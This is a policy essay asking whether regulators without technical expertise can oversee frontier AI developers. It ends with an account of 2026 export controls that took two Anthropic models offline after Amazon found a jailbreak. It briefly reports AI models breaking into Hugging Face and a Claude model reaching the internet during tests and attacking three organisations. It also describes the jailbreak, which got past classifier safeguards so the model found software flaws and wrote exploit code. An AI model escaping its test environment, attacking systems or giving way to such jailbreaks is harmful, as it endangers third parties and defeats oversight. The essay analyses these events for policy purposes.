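# Can regulators who lack technical expertise oversee frontier AI developers?

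## The argument and the bodies it concerns

Frontier AI developers are the companies that train the most capable AI models, such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. Since 2023 several governments have set up public bodies to examine these companies' models, and the European Union can now fine the companies. One objection to this kind of oversight is that officials know too little to tell a developer anything useful except to slow down. The developers employ many of the people who understand the models best, and few officials can match their knowledge.

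In steps, the argument runs like this:

1. Oversight is useful only when the overseer can tell a developer what to change.
2. An overseer can know what to change only by understanding the technology.
3. Regulators, meaning public bodies that can set or enforce legal duties on developers, lack that understanding.
4. The one instruction left to a regulator is therefore to go slower or to stop.

A regulator without technical expertise is in much the same position as a parent watching a child do something risky that the parent cannot do. Suppose a twelve-year-old is heating a mixture from a chemistry set on the kitchen stove. A parent who studied chemistry can tell the child to use half as much, open a window, or keep a particular bottle away from the bleach. A parent who didn't can see smoke and hear fizzing, and can tell the child to slow down or stop, but cannot identify the dangerous step.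 If two of the ingredients give off a poisonous gas, adding them slowly still produces it. Stopping works, but it also ends the harmless experiments, which the parent cannot distinguish from the dangerous ones.

The claim that regulators lack understanding is the easiest part of the argument to check, because it is a claim of fact. It could be true in Washington but not in London, or in 2023 but not in 2026. The argument also claims that useful oversight has to name a specific change. Hiring would not affect whether that is true, because it is a claim about what overseers do.

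Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, made the factual claim bluntly in a television interview in May 2023. "There's no way a non-industry person can understand what is possible," he said, as quoted by Futurism, adding that nobody in government could get it right. He concluded that the companies should agree on limits among themselves. He also complained, as Hetzner reported in *Former Google CEO Eric Schmidt tells government to leave A.I. regulation to Big Tech* (2023), that early government rules are "always written in a restrictive way". That comes close to the argument's last step, that officials who lack the knowledge to write precise rules write crude ones.

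The doubt came back in September 2026, after Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for government-supported limits on the pace of AI development. *Apply time-tested wisdom to new challenges from AI* (2026), an editorial in the Times Leader, doubted that even a handful of bureaucrats understand the models well. *There's a Right Way to Regulate AI* (2026), in The New Republic, argued that bankers can bluff the American agencies that supervise them by warning that a rule will bring the whole system down, because almost nobody really understands finance. It saw the same weakness in AI research. If the comparison is right, ignorance pushes officials towards leaving the industry alone rather than telling it to "slow down", so this failure differs from the one in step 4.

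The speed of AI development makes the gap in expertise harder to close. Brookings' *The three challenges of AI regulation* compares this pace to the Red Queen's race in Lewis Carroll, where a runner has to run flat out just to stay in the same place. An official who learned how last year's models work may know little about this year's. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh of the University of Cambridge told The New York Times that "there are no adults in this room", which Parekh quoted in *AI: Governments Frozen in the AI Headlights* (2026).

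### How developers make a frontier model, and where a government could step in

A frontier model is a very large neural network, a program whose behaviour depends on billions or trillions of adjustable numbers. To train one, a developer collects a huge amount of text, code and images and runs a procedure that adjusts the numbers until the network predicts this data well. The procedure runs on many thousands of specialised chips, often for weeks or months. The developer then trains the model further, on examples of good answers and on tasks a computer can mark, so that it follows instructions, refuses some requests and gets better at work such as programming.

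No engineer writes these skills in by hand. Even the developer has to test a trained model to learn what it can do, and here the kitchen comparison flatters the child, who does not fully know what is in the bottles either. The field calls a structured test of this kind an evaluation. Some evaluations measure capability, for instance whether a model can break into a computer network. Others look at how the model behaves when nobody has told it exactly what to do, or at how well its safeguards hold up against someone trying to get round them. (A safeguard is any measure that stops a model from doing something harmful or helping someone else to.)

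Developers usually release a model in stages, first to their own staff, sometimes next to a few chosen partners, and then to the public. The public mostly uses the model through a connection to computers that the developer controls or rents, so the developer can switch it off later. If a developer publishes the model's weights, which are its trained numbers, it cannot take them back.

A government could step in at any of these stages. Before training starts, it could require notice or permission for runs above a certain amount of computation ("compute"). During training, it could demand reports or send inspectors. It could require tests before release, and corrections or withdrawal afterwards. The choice of stage matters because a check at release does nothing about harm that a model causes while its developer is still testing it. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI disclosed that its models had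 broken into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models, and Anthropic disclosed that its model Claude had reached the internet during tests and attacked three organisations. The Greek news site Newsit, in *Η Κομισιόν βάζει στο «στόχαστρο» OpenAI και Anthropic για κυβερνοεπιθέσεις*, relayed a Bloomberg report that the European Commission was planning formal investigations of both companies.

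### Who oversees developers now

Three public bodies matter most here, and only one of them can give a developer an order.

The testing body in the United States is CAISI, a Commerce Department centre that the government renamed CAISSI in the autumn of 2026. It makes voluntary agreements with developers, runs unclassified evaluations for risks such as cyberattacks and biological or chemical weapons, and helps industry write voluntary standards, according to NIST's page on the *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*. Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI have agreed to evaluations before release, as NIST announced in *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing With Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI*. In November the Associated Press reported that the centre had no permanent leader and had stopped publishing its research, and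 that the White House had recently asked the centre's officials to report informally to a White House office (*Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting to the White House*, ABC News, 2026).

The UK AI Security Institute, or UK AISI, is a research organisation inside a government department. It tests leading models before and after release and tells ministers and allied governments what it finds, but it has no regulatory powers. Its founders were trying to fix officials' lack of technical expertise. In *Introducing the AI Safety Institute*, the founding paper under the institute's original name, ministers argued that responsible action on AI requires governments to develop "their own sophisticated technical and sociotechnical expertise". They planned to start with testing and use the results to inform later rules.

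Of the three bodies, only the EU AI Office is a regulator. It is part of the European Commission and enforces the EU's AI Act against companies that provide general-purpose AI models. Since 2 August 2026 it has been able to demand information, get access to models to evaluate them and require a company to reduce a risk. It can also fine a company up to €15 million or 3 percent of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, according to Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026). The Office sent its first formal information requests in August 2026.

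The same body does not always have both legal power and technical knowledge. In the spring of 2026, when governments were worried about Mythos, an Anthropic model with strong hacking abilities, the British institute was the only European authority to have tested it directly. The Decoder reported in *The EU wants to regulate AI...* that the Commission had met with Anthropic four or five times and still had no access. The Commission's enforcement powers had not yet taken effect, so the episode is weak evidence about how much access a regulator with such powers can get. It does suggest that expertise can help a body get access without legal power. The institute's staff help developers with their safety decisions, which probably gives companies a reason to grant them access.

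### The American position in 2026

Most frontier developers are American, so the US federal government's position matters most. In January 2025 President Trump revoked the previous administration's order directing the Commerce Department to collect the results of developers' red-team tests, in which people attack a model to find its weaknesses. Just Security's *The Mythos Recall and Washington's Missing AI Safety Playbook* traces the partial return to oversight in 2026.

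The main document is Executive Order 14409, which Trump signed on 2 June 2026 and the Federal Register published as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). It deals with one danger, the ability of AI models to attack computer systems. It gave agencies 60 days to build a classified process for measuring that ability. The director of the National Security Agency, the government's electronic spying and code-breaking service, decides how capable a model must be to count as a "covered frontier model". Developers can voluntarily give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before they release it to other trusted partners, and can work with officials to choose those partners. Under a separate clause, nothing in this part of the order authorises a compulsory licence or permit for new models.

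The order therefore gives the technical judgement to an agency with deep expertise in this area, but no power to act on what it learns. Even the voluntary version was scaled back before Trump signed it. He refused to sign an earlier text in May, telling reporters that he did not want to get in the way of America's lead, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). That draft allowed up to 90 days of access, and some in the industry had pushed for 14, according to the lobbying firm BGR Group's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026). In August the leading companies agreed to the finished framework at a White House meeting. Fortune reported in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren't happy* (2026) that the administration did not plan to publish the framework, so outsiders cannot see where the thresholds lie.

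The federal government still used compulsion. Ten days after Trump signed the order, the Commerce Department used export-control rules against two Anthropic models, and Anthropic took both offline.

On 29 September 2026, Trump and the leaders of six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX, which now owns xAI) signed a one-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence, the president's preferred term for AI. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord, Executive Orders, And Super Intelligence Task Force* (2026) describes four layers of control. Each company monitors its models during training and use for dangerous abilities and for signs that they are getting into computer systems they shouldn't. An internal team makes sure the monitoring works. An outside auditor or evaluator also assesses it, and an independent board committee receives the reports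 and makes sure the problems are fixed.

Business Standard's *US AI accord* points out that the government does not appoint the auditor and that the accord contains no common testing method. The accord also has no legal force. Trump called it "morally binding" and praised the companies for "tremendous self-policing", though the signatories left open the possibility of making its steps law later, as Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard reported in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026). Elon Musk, who also signed, compared the arrangement to "grading each other's homework", which he thought better than companies grading only their own, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *Tech leaders sign AI self-regulation pledge* (2026).

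On 3 December, administration officials met the signatories to set deadlines. The companies agreed to hire an external auditor by the end of 2026 and to have minimum standards for their internal controls by 31 January 2027, as CNA reported in *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026), but missing either deadline would not break the law.

In September 2026 the people asking for a slowdown included Amodei, who runs one of the companies that understand the technology best, while Musk and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, wanted safety measures to have time to catch up. The government refused. On the day of the accord, Trump said he would "never stifle the growth of a technology" of this size (Associated Press, 2026, earlier version of the same story). This is nearly the opposite of what one would expect from the argument. A regulator with little technical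 knowledge may have nothing more precise to say than "slow down", but it does not have to say even that. It can instead leave the judging to the companies, as Schmidt had wanted three years earlier.

### What any overseer has to do

Any overseer of a developer has four tasks. It has to find out what the developer is training, what the tests showed and what has gone wrong. It has to judge whether the risk is acceptable and, if not, what would reduce it. Then it has to order the change and check that the developer complied.

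CAISI and UK AISI gather and assess information as far as developers let them, but they cannot issue orders. The EU AI Office has legal powers for all four tasks, whether or not it is able to use them. Under the White House accord, the companies do most of the work themselves, with help from auditors they hire.

The argument that regulators lack the expertise to oversee AI developers is mainly about their ability to judge safety. A parent supervising a chemistry experiment in the kitchen needs to know chemistry only to judge whether it is safe. Any parent can read the labels on the bottles, turn off the gas, and check ten minutes later that it is still off. With AI models, tasks other than judging safety can also require expertise. An official who does not know what an evaluation measures may not know which results to ask for, and checking that a developer has really repaired a safeguard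 can take as much skill as finding the fault.

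## What a regulator can order when it cannot tell safe from dangerous

Regulators can base an order only on what they can observe. If a dangerous model and a harmless one look the same to officials, both will get the same treatment. Choosing at random would not help, because it would block the harmless model as often as the dangerous one. The argument from ignorance is therefore right that a regulator that cannot tell releases apart can give only blanket orders. But those orders include "stop" and "go ahead" as well as "slow down".

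### A worked example

The numbers in this example are illustrative, and nobody knows the real ones. Suppose developers want to release 100 models, and 5 of them are dangerous. Each safe release gives society 1 unit of benefit, and each dangerous one does 50 units of harm. If the regulator allows all 100, society gains 95 units and loses 250, for a total of −155. If it blocks all 100, the total is 0.

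If the regulator has a test that catches 80% of the dangerous releases and wrongly stops 10% of the safe ones, it stops 4 of the 5 dangerous models and, on average, 9.5 of the 95 safe ones. That leaves 85.5 safe releases and one dangerous one, for a total of 85.5 − 50 = +35.5.

If the harm from a dangerous release is only 10, allowing everything gives 95 − 50 = +45, which is now better than blocking everything. Using the test gives 85.5 − 10 = +75.5.

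| What the regulator does | Total if a dangerous release costs 50 | Total if it costs 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Allows everything | −155 | +45 |
| Blocks everything | 0 | 0 |
| Blocks half at random | −77.5 | +22.5 |
| Uses the test | +35.5 | +75.5 |

A regulator without a test has to guess whether it is better to allow every release or block every release. If a share *p* of releases is dangerous, and each of those does *L* times as much harm as a safe release does good, then allowing everything is better when *p* × *L* is less than 1 − *p*. If 5 releases in 100 are dangerous, the two orders are equally good when *L* is 19. Blocking releases at random gives a result between those of the two blanket orders on average, so a regulator that knows nothing about individual models gains nothing by compromising.

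People disagree about both the benefits and the harms in this sum. The essay *An FDA for AI Would Make America Less Safe* opposes copying the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), the American agency that must approve a medicine before a company can sell it. It argues that delaying a frontier model could do even more harm than delaying a treatment for a disease, because a general-purpose model can help with so many things, from reading medical scans to finding security flaws. Someone who agrees might value a safe release at 3 units instead of 1. Allowing every release then comes out ahead, at +35, even when a dangerous one does 50 units of harm.

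In *An FDA for AI?*, Carpenter and Ezell (2024) argue that FDA-style approval rules fit frontier AI poorly, partly because the product is hard to define and partly because nobody can put reliable probabilities on the harms, a condition called "Knightian uncertainty". If they are right, a regulator that cannot tell safe systems from dangerous ones also lacks the probabilities it would need to weigh its options.

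A fairly good test can also be worse than a ban. The test in the example lets one dangerous model through, so it does worse than blocking everything if the harm from that model exceeds 85.5. If the harm is 1,000, a test that wrongly stops 10% of safe releases would have to catch more than 98% of the dangerous ones to beat a total ban. Someone who thinks a dangerous model could kill a large part of humanity can therefore consistently prefer a ban to a test that would be acceptable in another industry.

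### Ignorance can produce a rubber stamp

When the loss from a dangerous release is 10, a regulator that cannot tell safe releases from dangerous ones does best to approve everything. So an ignorant regulator won't necessarily tell developers to slow down. Officials' decisions will depend on what they believe about the stakes, and probably also on whom people blame when something goes wrong.

Roots of Progress' *Who regulates the regulators?* describes how blame can make reviewers too strict. Each time a review fails to prevent some harm, people conclude that the process wasn't strict enough and tighten it, until reviewers overreach. The article's examples include the FDA and the ethics committees that approve research on people. The same could happen to an AI regulator, but only after a visible failure. Until then, most of the pressure on officials is likely to come from companies seeking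 approval.

Approval under a strict law can also become a formality. *Upcoming AI regulations are likely to make for an unsafer world* predicts that companies will present a more capable and more dangerous model as a slightly improved old one, to avoid the cost of certifying it again. It compares this to the Boeing 737 MAX 8, an airliner that Boeing presented as a variant of an older design; two of them crashed within five months. Officials who cannot measure what a model can do have to rely on the company to tell them which models are new.

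Officials who don't understand how models work can still tell some of them apart. They can find out how much computation went into a model, whether anybody tested it, and whether the developer's earlier models caused trouble. If heavy computation, a lack of testing, or past trouble is more common among dangerous models than safe ones, stopping models on those grounds is better than stopping them at random.

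Suppose, again with invented numbers, that 20 of the 100 releases are unusually large and that 4 of the 5 dangerous models are among them. A regulator that blocks those 20 lets through 79 safe models and one dangerous one. Counting the dangerous one as −50, the total is +29, not far below the +35.5 from the test. Officials can apply this rule without understanding neural networks. But someone has to find out that larger models are more often dangerous, and keep checking that this is still true, because developers may learn to get the same dangerous abilities from a smaller model.

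Officials can also rely on something easy to see that has little to do with danger, such as a developer's name. In one of the very short stories in *Ways I Expect AI Regulation To Increase Extinction Risk*, regulators approve training runs by large companies and military contractors but refuse a harmless experiment in interpretability, the study of how a model's internal workings produce its answers. The story is fiction, but the mistake is plausible because a familiar name is much easier to recognise than a safe experiment.

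### What a delay is worth

A slowdown differs from a ban because the models eventually come out. Suppose the regulator holds back all 100 releases for six months, and each safe release loses a tenth of its value by waiting. If nobody does anything useful in those six months, the same 5 dangerous models still come out. The 95 safe releases are then worth 85.5 in total, and each dangerous one does 50 in harm, so the result is 85.5 − 250 = −164.5, slightly worse than releasing everything at once.

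If developers or outside researchers use the time to find and fix 4 of the 5 dangerous models, 99 releases are safe and worth 0.9 each, and one is dangerous. The total is 89.1 − 50 = +39.1, a little better than the test. The regulator can get this result without technical knowledge, as long as other people have that knowledge and use the time.

"Learning" can be broad here. Grace (2022), in *Let's think about slowing down AI*, lists what might change if the world had an extra year or two. Safety researchers would get further, relations between governments might improve, and public opinion can move quickly, as it did in February 2020 when the pandemic was spreading. Grace also mentions a reason to wait before slowing down, which is that safety research may work better on more advanced models. If so, a delay imposed too early would use up months when there is little to learn.

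Carlsmith's *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety* starts from the point that safety work takes time, so restraint can help. But a shutdown of nearly all AI development could also stop the alignment research (work on making AI systems reliably do what people intend) that it was supposed to make time for. To avoid this, a regulator has to decide which experiments may continue. It therefore needs somebody who can tell a safety experiment from an attempt to build a more powerful model, and the two can look very similar.

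### The parent comparison, point by point

In most respects, a regulator is weaker than the comparison with a parent suggests, but it need not be as ignorant.

Neither a parent nor a child wants the child to breathe in poisonous gas, so when the parent asks what is in the brown bottle, the child will usually tell the truth. A developer doesn't want a disaster either, but it collects the revenue from a release while much of the harm would fall on other people. It also has rivals. In a 2023 interview with 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation that runs a podcast, the New York Times columnist Ezra Klein imagined OpenAI's staff warning in emails that a model wasn't ready while its leaders insisted on beating Google to market. A regulator has to consider this possibility whenever a company describes its own tests.

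CAISI and UK AISI cannot order a developer to stop work or do anything else. Even a regulator that can stop one developer may have no power over another one abroad.

Parents can also draw on experience, because they were once twelve and remember roughly how often such experiments end badly. The "5 in 100" in the worked example represents this kind of knowledge. Officials have no comparable experience with AI. Grace points out that regulators are ignorant about advanced AI partly because everyone is, since it did not yet exist in 2022. The models that developers will train next year do not exist yet either. But officials do have long experience with companies. People who have overseen drug makers or airlines know how a firm behaves when a failed safety test threatens a launch date, and they can use that knowledge without understanding neural networks.

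The parent can also ask someone who knows more. If a neighbour teaches chemistry, one phone call may be enough to replace "stop everything" with "put the bleach away". Governments can likewise hire specialists or ask a testing body such as the UK AI Security Institute. This is the weakest point of the argument against regulators, which shows at most that officials lack expertise of their own. Its conclusion follows only if they also can't get that expertise from others.

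Independent advice is hard to get, because many of the people who understand the models work for the developers. The advice also has to be good. Klein had talked to some auditors of AI models and was "very far from convinced" that anyone understood the models well enough to audit them. He worried about "audit-washing", in which people assume a model is fine just because it has been audited. In the worked example, with the cost of a dangerous release set at 50, an adviser who wrongly stops 10% of safe releases has to catch about two-thirds of the dangerous ones to do better than a total ban. If the adviser catches only half, the total is −39.5, which is much better than allowing everything but worse than a total ban.

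Companies can put pressure on regulators in ways that a twelve-year-old with a chemistry set can't put pressure on a parent. They can help pay for election campaigns, offer officials better jobs, or threaten to move somewhere with looser rules. Some in the industry pushed for a shorter testing period while the White House was drafting its June 2026 order, and the signed version has one. Officials who lack technical expertise are easier to lobby because, if a company tells them a rule is unworkable and they can't check, they have to either believe it or ignore it.

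Lobbyists sometimes ask for stricter rules. Scott Alexander, in *The Broader Fossil Fuel Community* (2022), describes how the biggest drug companies hire lobbyists and large legal departments and use the government to crush smaller competitors. The largest AI developers might welcome slow and expensive approvals for the same reason, if smaller developers couldn't afford them.

### Would clumsy rules still help?

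Some people are so eager to slow AI development that they don't mind if the regulators are ignorant. One forum post proposes an FDA for AI and hopes it will be a bad one. Its author believes that attempts to align AI have failed and that humanity's chance of survival is close to zero. On that assumption, the usual complaints about regulation become reasons to want it. Staff who have to fill in forms about their latest project's effect on jobs, or sit in meetings about discrimination lawsuits, have less time to build something that could kill everyone. Vaguely worded rules are welcome too, because they cover more projects.

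The author guesses that in at least 5% of possible worlds with intrusive agencies, bureaucracy would halt progress towards artificial general intelligence (AGI, meaning AI that can do most of what people can) indefinitely. The post gives no evidence for that figure, but its reasoning is coherent. If a dangerous model means the end of humanity, the harm is so great that a crude ban is better than almost any test. Even a delay in which nobody learns anything is worthwhile, because everybody lives a few years longer.

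Grace reaches a similar view from milder assumptions. If the aim is only to slow down a broad area of activity, "ignorant regulations do just fine at that every day", usually by accident. A person needs to understand much less about a car to break it than to make it run. One of Grace's examples of a technology held back by caution is vaccines against strep A, a bacterial infection. The FDA banned human trials of them from the 1970s to the 2000s, although the infection was killing 500,000 people a year worldwide. The example shows that officials can hold up a valuable technology for decades, and that a badly aimed delay can do serious harm.

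Critics of the forum post's idea reply that compliance staff couldn't tell dangerous systems from harmless ones and would therefore let dangerous ones through. The author answers that such officials would refuse everything. Officials who can't tell the difference could do either, for the reasons in the worked example. Events in the United States in 2026 fit the critics' prediction somewhat better, because apart from the June order against two Anthropic models, the federal government mostly let the companies judge which systems were dangerous.

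Paperwork may not slow developers for long, either. *Automated Compliance and the Regulation of AI* (2026) predicts that future AI systems will be able to do many compliance tasks cheaply and on their own. That would make careful rules less expensive to follow, but it would also weaken any plan that relies on compliance work to slow developers down, especially since those with the best models would probably complete the paperwork fastest.

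Another objection is that the most careful developers would slow down most. Alexander argued that a campaign against AI companies would most damage those "most capable of feeling shame", meaning DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic, and would hand their lead to companies that cared less about safety. He asked whether people would rather see OpenAI reach superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability) in 2040 or Facebook in 2044. He made up the dates, and conceded that a thirty-year gap might change the answer because safety research could advance enormously in that time.

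Alexander had a shaming campaign in mind. A law also binds companies that don't respond to shame, so the objection is weaker against regulation, at least within one country. It still applies between countries, and Alexander thought China was the biggest problem with any American slowdown. A badly drafted law could have the same effect at home if it covered companies that say they are building AGI but missed those that call a similar system a tool.

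Carlsmith, who works at Anthropic but writes only for himself, questions whether rivals will always race. He imagines two countries that could each rush to build superintelligence. He assumes the risk of human extinction is 50% if the first country wins the race, 60% if its competitor wins, and 10% if neither rushes. If the first country expects its competitor to hold back, it has a good reason to hold back too. The 10% figure depends on people using the slower route to make the technology safer.

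Clumsy rules might also make good ones harder to pass. Carlsmith warns that badly judged restraint could cause a political backlash without making anyone safer. *How valuable are weak AI safety regulations* considers whether weak rules lead to stronger ones or leave people doubting that they need more, and finds the evidence unclear. It still argues that the reduction in extinction risk easily justifies slower progress.

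One reader of *AI Regulation is Unsafe* (2024), an essay against regulating AI, replied that supporters of regulation know well how often it misfires but think worlds that don't regulate AGI are "even more doomed". In the worked example, this means that allowing everything scores terribly, which may well be true. But a clumsy rule that delays every model by six months lowers the total further, from −155 to −164.5, if nobody uses the time. Unless the extra months are valuable in themselves, as the forum post's author believes, supporters of clumsy rules have to explain who would learn what during the delay.

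### Release conditions instead of a bare slowdown

Klein also wanted AI development to slow down, but he didn't think that "We're going to slow you down" was a strong political position. He told 80,000 Hours that he would rather say "You need to achieve X before you can release a product," and gave interpretability as an example of X. He thought Congress could win a political fight for a standard that none of the major systems of 2023 would meet, because the companies did not yet know how. He admitted that meeting it might turn out to be impossible. He suggested making developers liable for foreseeable harm as another way to slow them down for a reason.

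Klein's interpretability rule would have worked as a ban on the day it took effect. Unlike in a bare slowdown, developers would have known what to do with the time and had a strong reason to do it, since they couldn't sell the product until they had. This makes it less likely that everyone waits and nobody learns anything. It also leaves much of the technical work to the developers, who have the most expertise.

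Somebody in government still has to choose X and recognise when a developer has achieved it. If X is a pass mark on a named test, an official can check the certificate without knowing much about AI, although the certificate is only as good as the test. If X is interpretability, checking would be much harder, because a developer could offer a convincing but wrong explanation of why its model gave a certain answer. Officials who couldn't tell the difference would have to accept every plausible explanation or reject them all.

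## The June 2026 order that took two Anthropic models offline

In June 2026 American officials had to decide whether to believe a developer's account of its own safeguards. Anthropic released two versions of a new model on 9 June. Fable 5 was for the public. Mythos 5, which has the same weights but fewer safeguards, went only to a small group of trusted partners, who use it to find and fix security holes. On 12 June the Commerce Department barred foreigners from using either version, and Anthropic switched both off for everyone.

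Fable's main protection was a set of classifiers, smaller AI systems that monitor a conversation and block requests on dangerous subjects. When a classifier blocks a request, an older and weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8, answers instead. Before the launch, Anthropic's staff, the US government, UK AISI and several private firms had spent thousands of hours trying to find a jailbreak, a way of getting a model to do what its safeguards should prevent. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), the test report published with the models, called breaking the cybersecurity safeguards extremely difficult "though not impossible".

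### From a phone call to a shutdown

Amazon, which has invested at least $13 billion in Anthropic and supplies it with computing power, found a jailbreak while testing Fable. Herrera and Nolan (2026), in *The week that changed AI*, reported that Amazon promptly told Anthropic. On 11 June, Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, also mentioned the jailbreak on a call with White House officials about something else. They sent him to the Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, who was leading the government's response to Mythos because AI-driven hacking could threaten banks. Cai and Haslett (2026), in *The whirlwind 24 hours that led to export controls on Anthropic*, give a slightly different account, in which Amazon was answering a government request for feedback. At least five other companies called senior officials, according to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026).

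The next day, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had three calls with about half a dozen officials. He argued that the jailbreak was narrow and that the officials had misunderstood it. The two sides disagree about what the government wanted. David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, said that officials had asked Anthropic to fix the problem or withdraw the model and that Amodei had refused. A source at Anthropic told Axios that the government called at 1 p.m., gave the company 90 minutes to take both models down, and provided no details of the threat.

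A letter from the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, arrived at 5:21 p.m. From then on, Anthropic needed a licence to give any foreign national anywhere in the world, including its own foreign employees, access to either model. Lutnick threatened criminal and civil penalties but did not explain why the restrictions were necessary, according to News Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026). Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so by about 10 p.m. it had shut off access for everyone.

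Lutnick seems to have wanted the models taken offline. A US official told Axios that when Amodei called to say the letter effectively meant doing that, Lutnick replied that this was the goal (*How the world's top AI models were revived*, 2026).

### Why officials used an export rule

Lutnick's legal tool was an "is informed" letter. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security, which controls exports of sensitive technology, can use such a letter to tell one company that it now needs a licence for a particular product. The requirement applies at once, with no public consultation. Jeffrey Kessler, who heads the bureau, later told Congress that other departments did not have to review the letter beforehand (S&P Global, 2026). The bureau had already used these letters to stop sales of advanced chips to China. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) calls the Anthropic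 case the first use of export controls on access to an AI model.

Under the "deemed export" rule, a company that gives controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States has legally exported it to that person's home country. The rule is harder to apply to Fable than to blueprints, because users receive only answers while the weights stay on a server. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* reports that the bureau wrote in 2016 that potential access to a technology does not count as receiving it, and that it has treated cloud computing as a service outside the rules. According to the essay, the government will probably reply that a foreign laboratory could train a copy of a model on its answers to a huge number of questions. Rozenshtein finds the legal basis plausible, partly because an answer that helps somebody build a cyberattack tool might itself be controlled technology.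 But he notes that the House of Representatives thought it necessary in January to pass a bill extending export rules to remote access.

A licence requirement controls who may receive a product. Officials cannot use it to order a developer to repair a safeguard or watch suspicious accounts more closely. They can only withhold the licence until the developer does what they want. This partly explains why the order was so blunt, but Lutnick could still have chosen a narrower group of recipients. The regulation he cited concerns military intelligence users from a defined set of countries, including Russia and China, while his letter covered every foreigner. Limiting the order to hostile countries would have changed little, since Anthropic was already blocking them, but exempting close allies would have made a considerable difference. The blogger thezvi pointed out in *The Once And Future Fable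 #3* that the government had shut out UK AISI, one of the main outside testers of Anthropic's models.

### How serious was the jailbreak?

Amazon's researchers had found a way to prompt Fable to point out security flaws in software. In one case it also wrote code showing how to exploit the flaw. Security staff need to find flaws to repair them, so the same answer can help a defender or an attacker.

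Anthropic's main defence was that attackers gained nothing new. It gave Amazon's examples to other models and published the results in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). Several less capable models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, found the same vulnerabilities. All eight models Anthropic tried, even its own small model Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the same exploit code.

Outside experts mostly agreed with Anthropic. Katie Moussouris, who runs the firm Luta Security and read the Amazon report, told Axios that the government's response "seems way out of line" with the report. She thought the researchers had asked the kind of questions that defenders ask every day. Anthropic had chosen to show her the report, but she said it wasn't paying her, according to an Atlantic article quoted by Willison (2026). More than a hundred security specialists signed an open letter asking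 the government to lift the order. They described models of this class as "quite good" but "not uniquely good" at finding and exploiting flaws, according to SC Media's *100 plus cyber leaders, experts urge feds not to block Fable access*.

Anthropic's comparison shows that weaker models could do what Amazon had got Fable to do, but not that Amazon's technique would fail to get something worse out of Fable on a harder target. Thezvi had proposed a test of this. Somebody would use Amazon's technique to attack, through Fable, real, unrepaired software in which Mythos had found a usable flaw and the weaker models could not. The attacker would not know where the flaw was. If they did no better than people using the weaker models, Anthropic would be right. The comparison Anthropic published about two weeks later covered only the flaws in Amazon's report.

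The government had good reasons to worry. Anthropic itself had repeatedly said that Mythos-class models were too good at hacking for public release. They can find unknown flaws in code that experts have checked for decades and combine them into a working attack without human help. If Fable's safeguards failed, anyone with an account might have had those abilities. The warning came from Amazon, which had a large financial stake in Anthropic's success. A White House official told Cai and Haslett that the government had checked Amazon's findings with the National Security Agency (NSA) and felt it had "proof". Officials had only hours or days to decide, and an attacker who used the model before then could have done damage that no later order would undo.

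However, the jailbreak can't explain the whole order. It bypassed Fable's safeguards, but Anthropic had already lifted the relevant ones in Mythos 5, so the jailbreak doesn't explain why Mythos was restricted too. *White House's export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access* (Albergotti, 2026) offers a possible reason, citing one unnamed source who says officials suspected that a group linked to China had used Mythos. Anthropic says officials never raised this during the dispute. Herrera and Nolan relay a Washington Post report that makes the suspicion more plausible. The government had approved 111 organisations for access to the earlier version of Mythos, and Anthropic later told officials that it had added about 50 more. One was a South Korean telecoms company that officials suspected of ties to China. The NSA was already pushing for emergency export controls before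 Fable came out. An export control was a fairly natural tool if officials were worried about who had access to Mythos.

Hoefer (2026), in *Did the US Government Just Set An AI Export Precedent*, distinguishes two tests a government could apply. The first, which Anthropic wanted officials to use, is whether a model lets an adversary do more than existing tools already allow. The second is only whether the model has a dangerous ability at all. The first test is stricter and requires officials to know what every other model can currently do. The second is much easier to administer, so Hoefer expects agencies to drift towards it, whether or not it is better. A lack of expertise could therefore make officials' criteria cruder, as well as their orders. Hoefer also sees an argument for the cruder test, since a government that waits for proof of added risk may act too late.

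### What the government's own testers did

CAISI seems to have tested the new model days before it went offline. According to Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*, those tests had little influence on the decision, which resulted from a struggle among presidential advisers, cabinet members and business leaders. But in July Kessler told Congress that the order "wasn't based on a phone call" but on the government's own evaluation of the risks. When a member asked whether his bureau had done that evaluation, he pointed to CAISI.

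Outsiders can't easily check which account is right, because in June the administration stopped CAISI from publishing its assessments. In their *Letter to Commerce Department on Frontier Model Export Controls* (2026), four House members from both parties asked the department to explain the technical evaluations behind the order, who had prepared them, and whether it had held every company's models to the same standard. Anthropic's system card suggests that CAISI was also less visible than its British counterpart before the launch. The card has separate sections on UK AISI's tests of the model's hacking ability and of its safeguards, but none on tests by CAISI.

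CAISI played a larger role after the models went offline. Anthropic sent engineers to Washington within two days, hoping to show that it had already solved the problem. The first talks ended in deadlock on 16 June. Tom Brown, one of the company's founders, went through the models' behaviour line by line with government specialists. CAISI and the NSA told Anthropic that its changes weren't good enough, according to the US official who spoke to Axios, and the company made further changes.

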